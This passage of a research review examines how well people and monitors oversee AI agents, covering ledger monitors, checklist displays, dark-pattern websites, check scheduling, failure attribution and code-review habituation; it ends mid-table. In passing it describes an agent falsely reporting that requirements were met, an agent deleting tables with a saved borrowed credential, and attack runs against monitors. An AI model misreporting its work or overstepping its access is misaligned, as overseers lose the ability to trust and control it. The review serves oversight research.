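The volunteers saw only correct statements, but in everyday use, software would have to work out the consequence. The ledger's monitor records the agent's actual operations and their effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. It also tracks ancestry. When an agent creates a file after reading several inputs, the new file inherits everything that those inputs came from:

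ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)

This rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read an input without copying any of it. Ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, because a legitimate file of summary totals also descends from the raw rows. The monitor has to check how the agent derived the file.

In a test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violating requests, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. It caught 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones. The cumulative figure fell to 20% when the monitor had no running record of earlier steps, and to 64% when the log had gaps.

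The researchers then let the monitor block any request that it flagged or couldn't judge. They tested this with two small language models as agents, using 120 attack runs for each. The number of runs in which an unauthorised action went ahead fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Automatic blocking therefore looks more promising than a better prompt for restrictions that software can check, although the people and the monitor judged different sets of requests.

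A reviewer who relies on the stated consequence will probably share the monitor's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and propose a study to test whether people notice deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) deliberately included errors in a display. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. The agent keeps a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

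One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study replaced the long trace with shorter summaries. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. Per-action approval may miss bad results for the same reason, because an agent can reach them through a series of sensible-looking steps.

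For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the new display and four with the original trace. When they correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original trace. Overall accuracy differed little, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the original trace.

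That small gain came from participants accepting more right answers. Judging from the published averages, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not reduce missed errors. It also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. That increase is worrying, although the sample is too small to estimate its size precisely.

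The checklist may have encouraged this confidence by repeating the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote its entries from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green check mark if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A clear display doesn't have to produce false confidence if its contents are correct. In the ledger study, where the statements were correct and came from recorded events, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than it did with the log.

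People can also try hard to check an agent's work and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although some defects were much harder to find than others. They could have got the missing evidence but didn't know which check to run, so showing them more of what the agent had done might not have helped.

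### Supervising an agent on a manipulative website

In the studies above, people mostly had to look back through an agent's work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied supervision while the agent appears to be working, in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. A GUI agent operates graphical interfaces by clicking and typing as a person would. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data.

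The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks alone and to supervise OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. The supervised runs were recordings. Participants could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

In a separate test without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five were also the ones that supervisors avoided least often:

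| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful setting already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

For the other 11 manipulations, supervisors' avoidance rates were between 90.9% and 100%, but much of this was due to Operator, which avoided those manipulations without help. The results were mixed when the decision was left to a person. Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that avoidance improved in ten, stayed the same in four and declined in two. Each rate is based on only about 11 people, so one person's decision could change it by nine points.

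Supervisors often did well by being cautious and stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This could prevent harm even when they hadn't recognised the manipulation. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

Tang and colleagues attribute the lower awareness to attentional tunnelling, in which a person focuses on the agent's chosen path and overlooks the rest of the page. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. Thirteen said they had to guess the reasons for the agent's choices. A prompt that describes a single action could similarly draw a reviewer's attention away from the alternatives.

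The recordings made the experiment consistent but removed part of a real supervisor's job, because participants who objected could skip the task but did not see what the agent would have tried next. The study tests how well people notice problems in an agent's present behaviour, not how well they predict the effects of refusing a step.

### How often to ask

If checking one step at a time doesn't show how the steps are connected, a reviewer could check several together. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when such checks save the most time in *When Should Users Check?*. In a preliminary study, they watched eight people review the work of commercial agents. The participants usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they searched the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first error, and waited for it to redo the rest.

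The researchers turned this routine into a model. The agent gets each step right with some probability, and after one error, everything that follows counts as wrong. At 90% accuracy per step, for example, the work is still correct after ten steps only 35% of the time. If the user last checked step i and will next check step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = check + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [find + correct + redo + T\*(m − 1)]

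Here, T\*(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j, and the sum covers every step m at which the first error could occur. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks that minimizes the expected time to finish. Checking more often takes more of the user's time but leaves less work to search and redo after an error.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred scheduled checks. Each check was 38% faster because there was less to review. Scheduled checks shortened completion time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when it made it in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

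The experiment measured time and preference, not whether people approved the right things. The model assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is correct, and it treats everything before a passed check as correct. If a reviewer let the raw invoice rows through at one check, the search after a later alarm would start after that check and miss them. The model also measures how serious an error is by the time it takes to redo the work, which makes little sense for a file already sent to an auditor. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include factors other than time and require a check before high-stakes actions.

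Their preliminary study comes closest to providing evidence about foresight. In three reviews of the cooking game, participants noticed an unexpected result but overlooked the first error because they had wrongly expected the agent to correct itself later. But these were only three cases, all from finished runs, and the researchers learned of these expectations from what participants said while reviewing, rather than by asking for predictions in advance.

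### Previews and steps still to come

The four main studies (Hossain et al., Grunde-McLaughlin et al., Tang et al. and Zhou et al.) all used problems that a person could trace to earlier steps or find on the current page. None of them asked participants to predict an agent's later steps and then scored the predictions. Their error rates therefore measure how well people notice and interpret existing evidence. People might do worse when the harmful step has not happened yet.

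One way to help reviewers predict an action's consequences is to show them an outcome before they approve it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) recommends a visual preview before an agent does anything irreversible or visible to other people. The students in its study were happy for an agent to search files without interruption but wanted to confirm before it sent an email. *Semantic Commit* (2025), which studied people updating an AI system's stored instructions, recommends "impact analysis", in which the software shows where it would make changes before making them. Both are design recommendations based on user studies, not measurements of whether previews make approvals more accurate.

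The technology for such previews is being developed to help agents choose their own actions. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes a system that predicts the screen that would follow each action an agent is considering. In one example, an agent that had to protect an Excel workbook with a password compared the predicted results of several clicks and chose "Protect Workbook". A human approver could look at the same predicted screens, but only the agent used them in this example. Caper's trial runs greatly reduced needless blocking, but their approver was also a language model, so they don't show what a person would do with the same information.

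A preview of the next screen would have missed the danger in the borrowed-credential example, just as a trial run would have. To reveal the later deletion, the software would also have had to simulate the agent's following steps. *Assistant or Actor?* notes that previewing every step may be infeasible, or may require speculative execution, which means running steps provisionally before anyone has approved them.

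Even good simulations would have to cover several possible futures. Suppose that approving a step leads to harm in 10% of the ways the agent might continue. A single simulated continuation would probably show no harm. The chance of seeing at least one harmful result would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five independent continuations and 88% with twenty. Someone would then have to read up to twenty long traces and recognise the harmful ones, which Grunde-McLaughlin's participants found difficult even with a single trace.

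## Tests of predicting delayed effects and finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers have tested foresight more directly by having people work with systems whose effects are delayed, or by asking them to predict an agent's next move. Others have asked experts to find the step that caused a run to fail. These tasks differ from approving an agent's actions, but they show the mistakes people make when they are paying attention.

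### Decisions whose effects arrive late

In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management, four people run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order. New beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Players are not allowed to confer, and only the retailer sees how much customers order, which is four cases a week at first and eight from week 5.

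Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, analysed 11 games played by 44 students and executives. The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark, which was the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule achieved in simulation with only the information the players had. Sterman used this benchmark because the game is too complicated for anyone to calculate the best possible play. Perfect play could not have cost more than the benchmark, so the average team's costs were at least ten times the lowest possible.

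The players' orders fitted this rule fairly well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on the way)

Here, α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of undelivered beer that they take into account. In Sterman's simulations, costs were lowest when both were 1. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 had a β above two-thirds. One factory manager had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. A player like that who is 12 cases short orders about eight cases a week for three weeks, because the shortfall hasn't changed. By the time the first delivery comes, they have ordered about 24 cases, twice what they needed.

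After the game, most players blamed the customers. When asked to sketch customer demand, they drew large swings, although demand had changed only once. Sterman argues that this mistake hinders learning, because players who blame customers try to forecast demand better instead of changing how they order. Uncertainty about demand was not the only cause of the swings in orders. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the distribution of customer demand and removed the usual operational causes of instability, but orders still swung more widely further up the supply chain.

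People also make mistakes about accumulation in much simpler problems. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a shop each minute for half an hour. All the students had studied calculus.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| When did the most people enter? | 96% |
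| When did the most people leave? | 95% |
| When were the most people in the shop? | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the shop? | 31% |

The shop is fullest when the two lines cross, because until then more people are entering than leaving. But 29% of the students chose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. They assumed that the total would follow the same pattern as the flow into it. The first two answers show that they could read the graph, so inattention probably doesn't explain the error. In further experiments, people still did poorly with fewer data points, different displays and more familiar settings.

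An agent's access to a system accumulates in a similar way. Suppose an agent receives five permissions early in a task and one more each hour after that, and nobody withdraws any. The requests become less frequent, but the agent has the most access at the end. A reviewer who judges the risk by the size of the latest request would make the students' mistake. A reviewer who forgets a permission that has not yet caused trouble resembles the factory manager who ignored beer that was still on the way. In the borrowed-credential example, the approval at step 5 did no harm until step 14.

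These comparisons suggest errors to look for, but can't show how often reviewers make them. Players in the beer game chose quantities, while a reviewer accepts or rejects someone else's proposal. A reviewer can also read a log, whereas the players knew little about what the others were doing. But the players saw their stock every week. A reviewer may never learn that an approval caused damage a month later, and would then have even less chance to improve than the players did.

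### Predicting an agent's next action

People can predict some agents quite well when the agent's world is small. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a grid in which agents avoid walls and move coloured blocks. Their software watches an agent, writes several short programs that might explain its behaviour, and uses the most likely ones to predict its next moves. It predicted human players about as accurately as other people did. This result only compares the software with people, however, and predicting a move on a fully visible grid is much easier than predicting which command a coding agent will write after an unexpected error.

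Even on a grid, one action can fit several plans. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated rescue engineer who moves east. The engineer might want to clear rubble as soon as possible or explore every room first, and each plan would lead to different actions next. Participants predicted the agent's later actions more accurately when they had an explanation based on a simple model of its behaviour, but they struggled to spot false statements in explanations.

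A coding agent's stated reason for a command might help a reviewer in the same way, provided it accurately describes what the agent will do. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well a person can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people predict a model's behaviour before and after they see its explanation, which separates what the explanation adds from what they could already guess. The same design would suit permission prompts. Reviewers could predict an agent's next five commands from the proposed command alone, then again after reading the agent's reason for it.

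Such a test would need to score predictions of individual runs. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants earned a bonus for predicting a chatbot's average answer across thousands of runs to within 10%. A reviewer could predict such an average well and still be wrong about a particular run.

Past success can also mislead people about where a model will succeed next. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people making this kind of inference across 79 tasks. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people had misjudged where the models were reliable. Those models are now old, but a reviewer today could easily make the same mistake, for example by assuming that an agent that has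 written good code all morning also understands the company's database.

These experiments use games, questions and simple simulations, so they do not show how accurately a developer can predict a coding agent's next ten steps, a prediction that per-action approval often requires.

### Predicting whether a run will succeed

The largest test of early prediction for coding agents uses software to make the forecasts. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded attempts to fix problems in code repositories. They trained predictors to estimate from the early part of an attempt whether it would succeed.

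A predictor can appear to do this well just by recognising easy tasks. Suppose agents make ten attempts at an easy task and succeed nine times, then make ten at a hard task and succeed once. A predictor gives every easy attempt the same high score and every hard attempt the same low score. If we pair each success with each failure and count how often the success scored higher, with half credit for ties, the result is

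(81 + ½ × 18) / 100 = 0.90

This measure is the AUC (area under the curve), where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictor gets 0.90 although it uses no information about how any attempt is going. If we compare only attempts at the same task, it gets 0.50.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens of transcript (tokens are words or parts of words), their neural predictor had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.51. Simpler predictors also stayed near chance. The early transcript helped slightly to distinguish easier tasks from harder ones, but not to predict which attempt at a given task would succeed. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

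One possible reason is that the outcome was still open, because most of the agents had not yet written the change that would succeed or fail. In the main dataset, 88% of the attempts had run a test by that point, but only 33% had made a detectable edit to the code. Another possible reason is that the predictors missed clues. The neural predictor had only 0.6 billion parameters, and an expert or a much larger model might detect more. Predicting success also differs from predicting harm. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a repair will work but still see that a script could delete customer records.

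The study also shows why a correct warning doesn't always justify stopping an agent. The researchers simulated stopping doubtful attempts and starting again within the same token budget. With 75,000 tokens per task, restarting based on the predictor's warnings solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting at random. Nearly all of that gain came from not interrupting easy tasks. In 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping rule, the agent solved more tasks at a lower average cost without interruptions.

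Restarts did badly partly because they discarded useful work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite another system in which restarting with the earlier code edits raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%. Refusing one command normally leaves the rest of the agent's work in place, so it should set the agent back less than a restart would.

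Software may predict side effects better if it learns from actual outcomes. *Software World Models* (2026) trained a coding agent on the consequences of executed changes to a system. The agent then identified more of the services that a change would affect and broke fewer of them. The paper adds that a forecast's usefulness depends on the location and type of its errors as well as its overall accuracy. For example, a forecast that is right about 99 test files but wrong about the live database is 99% accurate, but it would be a poor reason to approve the change.

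### Finding the step that caused a failure

Judging steps is easiest when each can be checked on its own. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. A person can see that a line of algebra is wrong without knowing what the model will write next. The project therefore showed that people can label steps on a large scale, but the task didn't require much foresight.

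An agent's mistake may be visible only through its effects. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Their dataset, Who&When, labels each of 184 failures with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which they define as follows:

decisive step = the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success

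To apply this definition, an annotator has to imagine a run in which the agent corrects the mistake and acts sensibly afterwards. The first mistake can therefore count as decisive even if the agent had several later chances to recover. But the annotators also had to choose the most serious mistakes, which may come later, so two people could agree about everything that happened and still choose different steps.

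The borrowed-credential example has this problem. Correcting any one of steps 5, 7, 11 and 14 would have saved the tables, so people who agree about cause and effect can still choose different steps because they disagree about what counts as a mistake. Someone who thinks the agent was wrong to use the owner's credential without a limit would choose step 5, while someone who thinks that was reasonable, since the migration needed the credential, would choose step 7, when the agent saved it for later use.

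For Who&When, three experts divided the failed runs among themselves. For each run, they named the agent and step that caused the failure, gave a reason, and marked the label if they were unsure of it. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, and discussed these until everyone agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels to make sure they were applying the same standards. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, while a person answering a permission prompt usually spends seconds.

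This procedure produced carefully considered labels, but only one person labelled each run in the first round, so it did not measure how often experts agree independently. The paper's disagreement rates cover only labels that someone had already marked as uncertain, so they can't be applied to the whole dataset.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides a better measure. Three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems each inspected the complete record of every run before they discussed it. The paper reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

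α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. The experts agreed far more often than chance would produce, but agreement between their separate judgments about the step was slightly too low even for tentative conclusions. They later reached unanimous agreement through discussion, which may have corrected oversights or led some of them to give way.

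Labellers can agree on where a failure happened but disagree on what went wrong. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two language models labelled failures in six kinds of task. The paper describes their agreement as generally high, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 for the type of failure. The calculation covered only failures that both models had independently called central, so it left out disagreements about which failures were central. Human experts settled the conflicts.

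Language models have done much worse than people at finding the step that caused a failure. On Who&When, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps, and a model can choose the wrong one. On *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of 148 human-annotated records, the best model scored 11%. Disagreement among annotators can't explain scores this low. However, the results come from models available in early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

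Some newer methods still assume that one step caused the failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores every step and picks the lowest as the decisive error. In principle, this works poorly when the harm comes from a combination of steps that each look acceptable, as in the invoice file case. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) moves away from a single answer by combining several perspectives on a run. It also has models explain each failure-inducing step and say what the agent should have done, which is closer to what a reviewer needs to know.

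### Whether disagreement limits foresight

An annotator with the whole record has all the information a reviewer had when the step was proposed, and also knows what happened next. The annotator can ignore the later events if they don't help, so the best possible judgment in hindsight is at least as accurate as the best possible forecast on the same question. If experts can't find the cause of a failure with the whole record, a reviewer probably could not have identified it in advance.

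The agreement figures allow a rough estimate of this limit. Suppose that each failure has one correct answer and that two annotators choose the same step in a share A of cases. Whenever they differ, at most one of them can be right, so their average accuracy is at most

(1 + A) / 2

If annotators had many steps to choose from and every mismatch counted as a full disagreement, the alpha of 0.64 means that they chose the same step in about 64% of cases. Their average accuracy would then be at most 82%, and it could be much lower because annotators who agree can both be wrong.

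The 82% limit applies to naming the decisive step. Preventing a failure can be easier, because refusing any step the harm depends on can prevent it. In the credential example, a reviewer could have refused the clean-up script because it didn't list the tables it would delete, without thinking about the credential.

In another respect, the reviewer's task is harder. Every run in Who&When had failed, so the annotators knew there was an error to find. A reviewer has to decide whether to object at all, usually in a run where nothing is wrong, and every needless refusal hinders the work. For these reasons, disagreement among annotators is only weak evidence about how accurate approvals can be. It is better evidence against expecting a reviewer to identify in advance the one step that will cause a failure.

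Knowing the result can also distort an annotator's judgment, through what psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told which outcome occurred rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

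Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that results also affect how people rate the quality of a decision, an effect known as outcome bias. Their participants judged medical decisions, such as whether to operate on a heart patient, and knew the odds the doctor had faced. They rated the same decision as better when the patient did well than when the patient died, and many did so even though they believed the result should not affect their rating.

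An annotator who knows that the tables are gone may therefore see an obvious mistake at step 5, where a careful reviewer would have seen a reasonable request. Hindsight bias makes the loss seem easier to predict than it was, and outcome bias makes the approval seem worse. Discussion may not remove either bias, because all the annotators know how the run ended. That knowledge could increase agreement by drawing their attention to the same suspicious step, or reduce it by making several ordinary steps look like mistakes. The agreement figures can't show which effect is stronger.

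This makes failure labels a poor standard for judging past reviewers. The labels can help developers repair a system, because a repair requires finding a change that would have prevented the failure, even if nobody could have foreseen that failure. Using the labels as training scores would give the agent an incentive to influence later outcomes, as simulated outcomes did.

Researchers could measure the effect of hindsight by stopping successful and failed runs at the same stage. One group of reviewers would see only what existed at that point and estimate the chance of harm. A second group would see the whole run and estimate what the chance had been at that point. If the researchers also continued each run many times from there, they could compare both estimates with how often harm followed, and use that rate to check an annotator's confident claim that "they should have known."

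## What code review shows about predicting later defects

Software teams have long used code review to judge changes before their consequences appear. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, a set of edits with a description, and a colleague approves it, comments on it or asks for revisions before anyone merges it into the shared code. A missed defect may do no harm for months, until a customer enters an unusual value or an attacker looks for it. Like someone approving an agent's step, the reviewer sees a local change and must predict its distant effects.

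Reviewers have more time and information than a person answering a permission prompt. They can spend minutes or hours on a change, read the surrounding code and question the author. The change is also finished, so they only have to predict how the code will behave once other people use it and build on it, not what its author will do next. They often know the author too. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies that link acceptance to a contributor's record and membership of the project. But a pull request has many more places where a defect could go unnoticed than a single command does.

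Much of what reviewers report concerns how easy code will be to understand and change, rather than whether it will fail. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which 77% of the issues reviewers found were of this kind and only 23% concerned what the code did. Bavota and Russo (2015) noted that heavily reviewed parts of a program tend to need fewer fixes after release, but this may be partly because teams that review carefully also test carefully. Researchers can measure how many defects reviewers catch only if they know which defects are there.

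### Planted vulnerabilities

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. None found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that they differed in how readily they reported a vulnerability, not only in how well they could tell real ones from false ones.

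*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz et al., 2021) reports an experiment that comes closer to separating the reasons reviewers miss defects. Its 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a change that failed to check data supplied by users. The researchers then told them the change contained a vulnerability and had them review it again. Many who had missed the flaw now found it, but 60 participants (41%) never did.

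All the participants had the code in front of them, so missing evidence can't explain much of this. Those who found the flaw only after the warning could recognise it but hadn't been looking for it. The other 60 missed it even when they knew it was there. Some may not have searched very hard, but others probably couldn't imagine how an attacker would use the code.

That explanation also fits the study's finding that participants found the flaw much more easily when the code pointed to a familiar attack. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form, and a program that doesn't check its input runs the command. A reviewer who has read about this attack can recognise the dangerous pattern without working out the consequences. When the code suggested no traditional attack, many participants missed the flaw even after the warning. Reviewers of agents may have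 the same trouble with harms that don't resemble a well-known accident.

After the warning, participants knew there was something to find, as did the annotators of failed agent runs. A fairer test would also give the warning about some changes without a vulnerability and count the false alarms.

In a later experiment with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) told some reviewers to focus on security. They estimated that this made those reviewers about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the change and its vulnerabilities. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) concludes that a developer's mental attitude affects detection.

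A similar instruction would be easy to add to a permission prompt, which could name a kind of harm to look for, such as data leaving the company. But the experiment can't show whether the instruction would still work after a hundred reviews, or whether people looking for one kind of harm overlook others.

Years of experience did not reliably predict accuracy. Edmundson and colleagues concluded that more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Tufano and colleagues found that developers with between 3 and 35 years of programming experience showed no significant difference by experience in whether they found planted issues, though a study of 29 people could have missed a modest effect. More specific practice did seem to matter in the 2021 experiment, where detection was related to how often participants reviewed code and how much they thought about security when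 writing it.

Feedback may explain part of this difference, because a developer who writes a bug usually has to fix it, while the reviewer who approved the code may never hear about the bug.

### Does knowing that an AI wrote the code change the review?

Developers report being stricter with code written by AI. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, 61.1% of whom said they needed more evidence before approving AI-written code. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the changes had passed automated tests. Their level of review experience made no reliable difference. That survey probably overstates the gap, because the question about AI always came second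 and asked specifically about a human explanation.

Reviewers' behaviour is less clear. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding assistants became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so the code itself couldn't explain any difference in how they read it.

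Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex. But their eyes did not make shorter jumps between resting points, and Khojah and colleagues use jump length to measure thoroughness. The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt.

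The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many each person found, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped. Wen and colleagues measured errors in judging AI-written programs, but their evaluators were students checking short exercises, and the model that wrote the programs was trained in an unusual way, so the results may not apply to professional review.

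Knowing that code is AI-generated seems to help people in some tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study by Ningzhi Tang and colleagues, in which 28 participants validated and repaired AI-generated code. Participants couldn't reliably tell on their own that the code was AI-generated. Those who knew it was checked it more and repaired it better, but had a higher workload.

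*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 385 developers accepted or rejected a proposed revision. The revision was either correct or incorrect, and was attributed to a person or to an AI. The attribution made no detectable difference to decisions. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the surrounding code was complex, whichever label they saw. If that pattern holds for agents' proposals, people will check them least effectively in the code where consequences are hardest to predict.

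The two results don't necessarily conflict. Tang's participants had to repair the code, which requires understanding it, while Singh's could accept a revision with one action. Extra suspicion is of little use to reviewers unless it leads them to run the code or trace what it does.

### Approval as reviewers get used to agents

Any extra care may also fade. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that people could stop noticing an AI label when nearly every change carries one. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for declining care in 11,429 reviews from public repositories, written by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents.

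The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed about the same.

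Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. Their main argument is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, whereas reviewers who had sensibly learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But reviewers normally have less to say when they approve a change than when they object to it, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if every reviewer read as carefully as before. Comments would also fall if the code improved.

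All the agents received updates during the seven months, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but this is weak evidence against the explanation that the code improved, because reviewers gain experience as time passes. The median response time also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 in the later half, but that includes time the pull request spent waiting for attention. Anthropic's planted commands are better evidence of declining vigilance, because those commands were known to be dangerous.

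### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 they wrote in early 2025. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

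Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company made up the difference mostly with automated reviews:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
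| Merged | 91% | 85% |

AI-authored changes got at least as much human attention as other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. People were about as likely to review them, wrote around 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Human attention fell across the company's code as a whole because there was more code than people could read.

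He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it is a weak measure of quality once reviewers become more lenient or software replaces them. The researchers put more weight on reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. If weaker review had let many more bad changes through, developers should have had to undo more of them. Instead, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

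### Why the flat revert rate doesn't vindicate review

Review is only one of the things that determine how often developers revert a change. Roughly,

revert rate = d × (1 − c) × n

where d is the share of proposed changes that are defective, c is the share of those that review catches, and n is the share of merged defects that someone later notices and fixes by reverting the change. These invented figures give the same revert rate in three different situations:

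| Situation | d | c | n | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review catches half the defects | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| The code improves and review catches nothing | 5% | 0% | 20% | 1% |
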